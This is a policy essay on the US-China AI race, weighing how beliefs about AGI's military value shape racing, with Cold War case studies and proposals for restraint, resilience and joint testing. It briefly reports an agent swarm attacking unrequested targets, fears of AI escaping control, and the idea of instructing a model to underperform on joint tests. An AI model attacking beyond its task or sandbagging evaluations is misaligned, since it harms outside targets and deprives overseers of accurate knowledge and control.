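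Company leaders make stronger claims. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei wrote in a January 2026 essay that China is the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI, and that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me". His company, Anthropic, argued in a policy paper the same year that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, nevertheless proposes slowing AI progress. AI has begun to speed up its own development, and in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the whole internet. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators inside every frontier company, coordinated limits on progress among companies in democracies, and an attempt to reach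 agreement with authoritarian governments. He says pacing doesn't mean halting training.

Amodei's view of China limits how much he would slow down. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. But he would let democracies slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects, because a China that got ahead could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Most careful estimates in 2026 put that lead at four to nine months, so using all of it would still give less than the year he wants at minimum. The rest would have to come from a longer lead or an agreement with China. If he thought the military danger was smaller, he could support a longer pause without waiting for either.

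Bauschard objects that the military claim is "more asserted than demonstrated". A country can lead in benchmarks, cyber attack, robotics, manufacturing or adoption without leading in the others. He wants anyone who warns of a Chinese lead to name the capability and show that it works outside a benchmark, defeats countermeasures, scales and lasts. He would take seriously a Chinese system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that American systems could not detect, counter or recover from. That scenario has little to do with drones and is close to the temporary window in cyber attack, for which there is at least some experimental evidence.

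The sentence on drones in Amodei's essay does not meet this standard. The argument in the essay's second part about the quantity of intellect in a data centre goes further, but it still relies on factories and armies to turn that intellect into force. Another of Bauschard's criticisms is less fair. He says Amodei warns that AI may escape control but assumes that China's AI will obey its government. In the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects could lose control of their AI too, and he fears domination only if they keep control.

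Amodei also has a commercial interest in the subject. Mueller warns that companies and individuals have strong incentives to exaggerate AGI's potential because this attracts investment, and that the American government has much less influence on beliefs about it. Amodei may still be sincere. Anthropic loses some sales by refusing to serve companies under Chinese control, which suggests that its leaders mean what they say about China.

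### What China's plans and its army newspaper show

China's government published its AI+ plan in August 2025. The plan's headline targets are 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and many Western analysts infer that Beijing cares more about spreading AI through the economy than about reaching AGI first. In June 2025, Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had found little evidence of an AGI effort directed from the top. Kyle Chan of RAND reached a similar view in February 2026, noting that official documents rarely mention AGI. CNAS concluded in August 2026 that AGI was becoming a higher priority for Beijing but was not the "North Star" that it is in Silicon Valley.

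Part of the disagreement is about translation. The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation argued in October 2025 that AGI had quietly become central to Beijing's strategy, and he relied heavily on documents that use this term. Many of those documents make more sense if officials meant general-purpose AI.

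The armed forces may think differently, and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that he could not see into China's defence sector. In January 2025 *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), published a full-page article on AGI and war by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defense University. Hu, who held the rank of major general, designed the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. The article uses the ambiguous Chinese term once and then the English abbreviation "AGI", so it is clearly about AGI.

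Rong and Hu argue that AGI would do more than improve existing weapons. They compare present AI to cyber weapons, which they think many countries once overrated, but they expect AGI to accelerate science and make autonomous weapons strong in attack and hard to defend against. The best defence might then be to strike first. Fearon, by contrast, expects AI to favour the defender on balance once both sides have it. If China's generals agree with Rong and Hu, they have more reason to fear an American lead and to cheat on a halt.

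But Rong and Hu also warn that without experience of AGI it is easy to overestimate an adversary, that AGI could make leaders recklessly confident, and that people might lose control of it. They end by urging readers to prepare for a surprise attack by an enemy with AGI. Over the following year, Chinese military writers turned to more practical subjects, such as procurement and how to use DeepSeek's models, and nobody seems to have developed Rong and Hu's argument in public. Editors check that articles in *PLA Daily* fit the positions of the army and the Party, so officers could publish this view, but publication did not make it official policy.

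### Why public words say little about private belief

Leaders speak to rivals, voters, investors and their own officials, and they may have reasons to exaggerate a weapon's importance or play it down. An analyst who relied on what Stalin said about atomic bombs or what Vladimir Putin said about AI would have misjudged their priorities. In September 1946, more than a year after setting up a crash programme to build an atomic bomb, Stalin told a British journalist that such bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves and could not decide a war. Putin told students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, but Russia has not produced a frontier model since.

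Readers' expectations also affect how they interpret official statements. In July 2026, Xi Jinping gave a speech that presented Beijing as the leader of a new global order for AI. CSIS's *Red Kraken* interprets it as a declaration that China intends to dominate the United States in the AI race. But a government that wanted to write the international rules for AI and sell its products abroad could have given the same speech.

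China's behaviour is ambiguous as well. In January 2026 the head of Alibaba's Qwen team, Lin Junyang, said that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. A government in that position might well concentrate on adoption even if it thought AGI would be decisive, because it could not expect to win a race to build it. Mueller suggests that China might let the Americans build AGI first, steal the results and put them to better use. In that case the AI+ plan would be better evidence of China's shortage of chips than of its beliefs, and a better supply of chips could change the policy quickly.

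An anonymous survey that asked officials for probabilities would avoid some of these problems. It could ask how likely a six-month lead in AGI would be to let one side disarm the other. The answers would have to be precise, because in the earlier game example a 1.4% chance of decisive advantage was enough to justify racing, but few people can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 3% one. The survey should also ask what officials think the other side believes, because that alone may lead a government to race.

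### Other reasons to race

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) say that an all-out race to AGI results from one expectation, that the first state to get there will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage over its rivals. The present race has other causes too.

Money is the most obvious motive for racing to build more capable AI. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes a handful of companies competing for market share and investors' cash. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and has told investors that its potential market exceeds $30 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic would compete for that market even if China had no AI industry, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says commercial incentives make the risks worse. In China, too, DeepSeek's founder has named AGI as his company's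 goal, whatever the government's priorities are.

Governments also compete for prestige. In April 1961, a week after the first Soviet cosmonaut orbited the Earth, President Kennedy asked his vice president for a space programme "which promises dramatic results in which we could win". The moon landing had little direct military value, yet the United States spent about $25 billion on it. Leaders might want to be first to AGI for the same reason, even if their generals told them it would not win a war.

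Domestic politics can discourage restraint. Amodei's plan would let companies keep training and would preserve America's lead, but the headline of Leavy's article still called it a gift to China. A president who signed an actual halt could expect harsher criticism, and might refuse for that reason even while privately doubting that AGI had much military value.

Profit and prestige are strong reasons to reject a halt or withdraw from it publicly, but weaker reasons to cheat on one secretly. A company can't openly sell a model that its government trained in secret, and a hidden achievement brings no prestige. Some profit would remain, because a secret model could help design drugs or chips that a company then sold without explaining where the ideas came from. Military advantage loses much less of its value when kept secret, and secrecy would increase the advantage in a surprise attack. Correcting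 beliefs about military value should therefore do more to prevent secret training than to get a halt signed.

Officials could also continue to fear their rival's beliefs about AI after a halt. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American companies' work if it believed they were nearing AGI, in order to act before the advantage became permanent. American officials who expected this would have a reason to race or to prepare for war, even if they thought AGI would give them no such advantage.

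In the opening paper of the volume that includes Mueller's chapter, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states have to guess how far their rivals have got. She suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer. In the next paper, Miles Brundage argues that speed itself is the danger, because competitors under pressure neglect safety. A halt just below AGI would relieve that pressure, but it could prolong the ambiguous period Kreps describes. Inspections could reduce the guesswork, for example by showing whether a rival's chips are training a new model, but they could not reveal what the rival's leaders expect that model to do.

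## Past attempts to correct beliefs about a weapon, and present proposals

Governments have changed their minds about weapons before. During the Cold War, evidence helped persuade Soviet leaders that they could beat a missile defence they had feared, and helped persuade American leaders that germ weapons were not worth keeping. Agreements followed in both cases, though the Soviet Union secretly broke the one on germ weapons. Evidence also convinced American leaders that the Soviet missile force was tiny, but they kept building missiles.

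### Soviet scientists and Star Wars

In March 1983 President Reagan announced a research programme on weapons to destroy ballistic missiles in flight. It was later officially named the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), and critics called it Star Wars. Soviet leaders thought it was meant to weaken their ability to retaliate after an American first strike. Pimpale expects AI-designed interceptors to weaken a country's ability to retaliate after a first strike.

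Soviet physicists soon doubted that the Strategic Defense Initiative would work. Pavel Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* reconstructs the debate from a Central Committee adviser's papers. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of lasers and similar weapons were unlikely before about 2000. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Promise Stiff Response to 'Star Wars'* describes a December 1985 press conference at which Soviet officials listed countermeasures, such as space mines and missile coatings that deflect lasers. Velikhov told reporters that his country would not join in such "adventures".

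The Soviet leadership had approved a large programme of its own five months earlier. The defence industry had proposed the programme, and the physicists' doubts did not stop it. In their reports, the physicists had also called for more research on directed-energy weapons, which may have helped the industry make its case. The programme did not commit anyone to deploying anything, and many of its projects were old ones whose managers wanted more secure funding.

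At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear forces on condition that the United States confine its SDI research to the laboratory. Reagan refused. The Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260* reproduces his complaint that this package was aimed at killing SDI. In February 1987 the physicist Andrei Sakharov, recently back from seven years of internal exile, told a forum in Moscow that SDI would never matter militarily and that arms cuts should not depend on it. Two weeks later Gorbachev took intermediate-range missiles out of the package. He and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty that December, and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it.

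The physicist von Hippel (2017), who helped to organise the forum, recalls that the Soviet leadership endorsed Sakharov's view. The timing is consistent with Sakharov's influence, but Gorbachev had already begun to change his position. According to the National Security Archive, Politburo notes show that he had largely accepted Reagan's formula for SDI research by 30 October 1986, when Sakharov was still in exile. The Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) records that American visitors, including Henry Kissinger, also told the Soviet military leadership that the talks could not progress while the issues were linked. Gorbachev wanted to reduce the burden of military spending, and separating these talks risked little because SDI mainly threatened long-range missiles, which the INF Treaty did not cover.

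The advice about countermeasures probably mattered more for what came next. Two days after Reykjavik, the Politburo asked for plans to defeat a missile defence in space. The plans reached the Defence Council in July 1987, five months after Gorbachev had separated the talks, and relied mostly on proven and fairly cheap technology. They included engines that burned out sooner, better decoys and weapons against satellites. One study proposed fitting a heavy missile with eight second stages, so that it would split into many targets early in flight. Podvig thinks these plans gave Soviet leaders the confidence to pursue cuts in long-range missiles. The leaders never carried out the main set of missile countermeasures, because they were satisfied with knowing that they could.

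Some of Reagan's admirers argue that SDI frightened the Soviet Union into making concessions. Podvig finds little support for this. The Soviet negotiating position hardly changed when talks resumed in the mid-1980s, and few of the Soviet projects to counter SDI were new, so they added little to spending. He concludes that SDI delayed agreement. The historians Svetlana Savranskaya and Thomas Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, put more weight on how each side's planning reacted to the other's.

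Podvig also shows that years of scepticism from physicists were not enough to overcome the defence industry. The industry's showpiece, an orbiting laser called Skif, lost its protectors only when it threatened an agreement that Gorbachev wanted. In February 1987, as he was preparing his offer, officials cancelled most of the weapons experiments on the first test spacecraft. It launched in May but failed to reach orbit because of a software error, and by September all work on its successor had stopped.

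### Germ weapons that one side gave up

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, restricted American research to defence and promised to get rid of the stockpile. Jonathan Tucker's *A Farewell to Germs* (2002) describes the advice behind the decision. Nixon's science advisers and the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who knew Kissinger, argued that germ weapons were unreliable and added little to the security of a country with nuclear weapons. They also argued that American development of these weapons was helping to give much weaker states a cheap means of mass killing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option open.

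The advisers argued that the United States should renounce the weapons because it did not need them and would be worse off if others had them. They were not claiming that the weapons would fail. In trials over the Pacific in the 1960s, American forces had sprayed germs from aircraft, infecting animals across large areas of sea.

Nixon had other reasons to renounce biological weapons. Protesters were attacking the use of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam, thousands of sheep had died near an Army test site in Utah in 1968, and Britain had proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. Renouncing the weapons let Nixon make a peaceful gesture while giving up little. These pressures might well have failed if the armed forces had considered the weapons essential.

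The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and banned developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. It had no inspections, which American officials could accept partly because they thought a country that cheated would gain little.

Soviet leaders judged differently. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes how the Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its work, largely through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Prominent biologists had told the leadership that genetic engineering would produce better weapons, and the programme brought their field money and equipment. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat, and Russia did not admit until 1992 that the programme had existed.

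Many Soviet officials seem to have assumed that the Americans were cheating as well. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) that the United States encouraged this assumption by feeding Moscow false reports of a secret American germ programme. Historians do not know how much those reports mattered. If Garthoff is right, one part of the American government was undermining a correction another part had just announced.

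The Soviet programme is the clearest historical example of a country defecting because of its beliefs about a weapon. The programme brought no visible military or political gain, and a secret arsenal could not deter countries that did not know about it, yet the Soviet Union broke the convention for as long as it was a party to it. In the earlier game example, a country that wrongly assumed its rival shared its doubts ended up worse off. The United States made the same mistake about the Soviet Union but escaped serious harm, largely because it still had nuclear weapons.

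### The missile gap closed and the missiles kept coming

After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In early 1960, American intelligence agencies predicted that he might have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles on launchers by the middle of 1961. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, tended to give the highest estimates. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the supposed missile gap.

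Satellite photographs ended the belief in a missile gap. In September 1961 a new National Intelligence Estimate put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, and historians now think there were about four. In October Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defense secretary, announced that even after a Soviet surprise attack, the United States could strike back at least as hard as the Soviet Union could strike first.

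Kennedy had already decided to speed up the American missile programmes, and he did not reverse that decision. By 1967 the United States had deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles on land and 656 Polaris missiles in submarines. Desmond Ball's *Politics and Force Levels* (1980) explains these numbers largely as the result of a bargain between the White House, Congress and the armed services. Some of Kennedy's advisers thought several hundred Minuteman missiles would be enough, while the Air Force wanted thousands.

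Defense Secretary Robert McNamara gave a more respectable reason in a September 1967 speech. He said the United States had prepared for the force that the Soviet Union could have built, and would have needed fewer missiles if it had known more about Soviet plans. Satellites had counted the launchers that existed in 1961, but they could not show what the Soviet Union planned to have in 1965. Tests of AI have the same limit, since they can measure a threshold model but not its successor.

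The correction may also have made a crisis more likely. Gilpatric publicly exposed Khrushchev's bluff. A year later, Khrushchev secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba. Many historians think he wanted a quick way to make up for his weakness, though he also wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government. By the early 1970s, the Soviet Union had built about 1,500 intercontinental missiles.

### What made a correction work

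Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and each government had several reasons for what it did. The cases still suggest which conditions help correct beliefs about a weapon.

| Whose belief | Who supplied the evidence | Could they check it? | Domestic interest in the weapon | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet leaders on Star Wars | Their own physicists | Yes, with their own calculations | Strong, until a treaty was in prospect | INF Treaty |
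| American leaders on germ weapons | Their own science advisers | Yes, from their own trials | Weak | Renunciation |
| Soviet leaders on germ weapons | Mainly the Americans | No | Strong | Secret programme |
| American leaders on the missile gap | Their own satellites | Yes | Strong | Continued build-up |

Leaders changed their minds when the evidence came from people they trusted on their own side. Sakharov was especially credible because he had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and had been exiled for criticising his government, so nobody could easily call him ignorant or obedient. Chinese leaders are likewise more likely to believe doubts about the military value of AI from a Chinese general than from an American think tank.

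The two sides did not always have to agree about a weapon. Reagan continued to believe in SDI, but Soviet countermeasures would have worked whatever he believed. A halt depends more on agreement. In the game models, persuading only one government either changed nothing or left that government worse off.

The absence of strong domestic interests is the hardest condition for AI to meet. Germ weapons had no commercial market, and few Americans lost their careers when Nixon renounced the weapons. AI companies have customers, investors and political influence whether or not their models give a military advantage. Even a government convinced by the sceptics could face the kind of pressure that kept the Minuteman programme going after belief in the missile gap ended. Gorbachev overcame resistance from his defence industry only once he could offer a treaty in place of its programmes, so sceptical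 evidence may have little effect until a halt is under negotiation.

### Promising not to use an advantage

One current proposal would change what rivals expect a country to do with a military advantage from AI, but not their beliefs about the advantage itself. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it a decisive advantage. It aims to keep a rival from attacking first out of fear. The same promise would make a halt easier to keep, because a state that fears defeat less has less reason to cheat in self-defence.

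But an aggressive state has every reason to make the same promise. Suppose such a state values dominating its rival at *V* and would lose reputation worth *m* by breaking its promise. In Patell and Guest's model, the state gains *V* − *m* by waiting until it has the advantage and then breaking its word. The promise therefore holds only if *m* is at least as large as *V*. If *V* is 100 and *m* is 5, the state gains 95 by breaking its promise.

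Paying a large sum in advance does not help either. If war costs 20, a peaceful state would pay up to 20 to avoid it, while an aggressive state would pay up to 120, because avoiding war also preserves its chance to dominate. The larger the payment, the more likely it is that only an aggressive state would make it.

Scepticism about military advantage would reduce the reputational loss needed to make such promises credible. If everyone believed that *V* was 3, the same loss of 5 would be enough. But the relevant *V* is what the stronger state believes it could gain, and its rival has to know what it believes.

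Patell and Guest add two problems specific to AI. A penalty that looks large today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer. And a government may change its intentions once it has overwhelming power, or voters may replace it, so sincere promises by the present one prove little about the next. They therefore look for penalties and limits that do not depend on good intentions:

- The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if it broke its promise.
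- Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how models behave, although they cannot yet make models follow such rules reliably.
- Engineers could build weapons that disable themselves outside permitted areas, or that fire only after an enemy attack. The second kind would need sensors that neither side could fool.
- Congress could require consultation before any first strike. One earlier bill covered only combat involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week, which an AI-enabled strike might not do.

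Moving chips abroad looks like the most useful proposal for a halt, since the host country could also watch for forbidden training. Nearly all the others are hard to verify, because a rival would need to know that no hidden system lacked the promised limits. Patell and Guest acknowledge that rivals could infer from tighter rules for secret AI weapons that such weapons were coming. A government trying to reassure everyone might then make the advantage seem larger.

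They think modest measures may be enough because a rival is unlikely to be certain of the danger. Suppose it sees a 30% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 30% chance that the United States would get one first, and a 50% chance that it would then use it. The combined risk is 4.5%. If restraint measures cut the 50% to 20%, the combined risk falls to 1.8%. That reduction may well prevent a war. It is less likely to prevent cheating, which would harm the rival far less than war would. In the earlier game example, a 1.4% chance of decisive advantage was enough to justify racing.

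### Making a rival's lead less useful

Frelinger and Mueller propose AGI Rideout, a strategy that does not rely on promises. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. The strategy draws on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. It is meant to prevent disaster whoever leads the AI race, and would neither win the race nor slow it down.

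Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, suggests that a strategy of this kind might include dispersing and hardening data centres, greatly improving cybersecurity, practising running essential services after an attack and preserving the ability to retaliate. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many uneven steps, so that no state ever gets a single moment when it could disarm the rest. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues for investing in resilience on competitive grounds, because it could help a country that doesn't reach advanced AI first to pull ahead later.

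This resembles what reassured the Soviet Union about Star Wars. Soviet leaders knew how to get their missiles past Reagan's defences, so they did not have to believe his assurances. In the RAND game model, a country that can withstand an attack raises its own payoff from coming second and lowers the leader's payoff from coming first. A state could also do much of this work during a halt.

SDI was itself a defence, and Soviet leaders feared it because a country that can absorb retaliation can attack more safely. Chinese leaders could interpret a large American resilience programme in the same way. The risk is smaller for measures that keep hospitals and power stations running than for interceptors or tools that disable an enemy's AI. Resilience can discourage a rival only if the rival knows about it, and some measures are hard to make visible. A country can show that it can run its power stations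 by hand without revealing much, but it cannot publish the details of its network defences.

Both strategies also fit poorly with a halt. Mazarr wants the United States to keep investing in AI so that it does not fall decisively behind, and he thinks trust between Washington and Beijing is too low for promises alone to solve the problem. A government could adopt all of his measures and still keep training frontier models.

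### Testing together

In her chapter of a volume with colleagues, Sarah Kreps considers the long, ambiguous period before AGI the main danger. She wants states to know more about one another's progress so that they don't assume the worst. She would settle for indicators that others can observe, such as published evaluations and the amount of computing power in use, and does not expect anyone to publish model weights or accept a supranational authority. Governments and companies could also run their own crisis simulations under shared rules for assumptions and stress tests, then compare the results.

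Her historical example is the period from 1945 to 1962, when the superpowers knew little about each other's forces and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Khrushchev exploited American uncertainty over Berlin. But the Cuban crisis came a year after American satellites had revealed the size of the Soviet missile force, and Soviet leaders had always known they were weaker. Better information may reassure a country that had overestimated its rival, but alarm the rival if it had been hiding its weakness.

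Kreps also assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Miles Brundage, writing in the same volume, expected AI to do almost every valuable computer task better than people by the end of 2027. If Brundage is closer to right, the ambiguous period will be much shorter than Kreps fears, and governments will have less time to build the shared methods she recommends.

A halt would make this kind of testing more useful. In a race, a result can be out of date within months. If training has stopped, findings about the best model stay current, and both sides have time to repeat the test.

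A useful joint test would have to measure both a model's raw skill and how much of its advantage remains once the other side adapts. Sceptics claim that this advantage shrinks, so the testers should give defenders the same model and some time to use it. American and Chinese institutes could, for example, attack identical simulated networks before and after a month of AI-assisted repairs. If the success rate fell from 100% to 10%, a lead in cyber attack would look short-lived. If it fell only to 80%, the sceptics would be wrong about that kind of network. The institutes could share their scores without revealing their attack methods.

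Even good test scores would not show how much a model would help in a war. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that Beijing might form an accurate picture of American AI development and still fail to predict its consequences. Officers would have to work out what a test result meant for actual radars, power grids and supply units, and few armed forces would let foreigners help with that.

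### Why the evidence might not persuade

States often gain by misrepresenting their strength. James Fearon showed in a 1995 article that this can cause wars that both sides would have avoided had they known the truth. A weak state exaggerates its strength to deter attack or win concessions, as Khrushchev did, while a strong one may hide its capabilities so that a rival does not prepare. In a joint AI test, either side could bring its second-best model or instruct its best one to underperform. Kreps acknowledges that a state that is open about its AI while its rival stays secretive may put itself at a disadvantage.

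Military planners also have good reasons to assume the worst, because they may lose a war if they dismiss a weapon that later appears, whereas preparing for one that never appears wastes money. If the first mistake is 50 times as bad as the second, planners should prepare whenever the chance of the weapon is above about 2% (1/51). Tests are unlikely to bring the estimate that low for a system nobody has built.

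Reassurance from a rival is also suspect because the country in the lead would like everyone else to believe that being behind does not matter. An American study which found that frontier AI gives little military advantage would look odd to Chinese officials while the United States was restricting chip exports to preserve that advantage. American officials would be just as wary of a Chinese general who called AGI overrated. Joint work between scientists can reduce this suspicion. Velikhov's colleagues worked closely with American physicists on SDI, but Soviet leaders still approved their own programme in 1985.

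Honest testing might also show that the advantage is real. GPT-6 Astra compromised the UK AI Security Institute's hardened network in every completed run, and a joint test could confirm that result against prepared defenders. Publishing the confirmation would give both governments a stronger reason to race. States that want a halt would therefore be wise to agree on inspections before they test, so that some restraint is already in place if the tests confirm the advantage.

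The American decision to give up germ weapons suggests an argument that could survive such a result. Nixon's advisers knew from the Pacific trials that the weapons could work, but recommended giving them up because a nuclear power did not need them and weaker states might copy them. A government could reason similarly about AI cyber weapons, since rivals and criminals have tended to get similar models within months. Leaders in Beijing or Washington would find that reasoning less persuasive during a crisis over Taiwan, when even a brief advantage in cyber attack might be enough.
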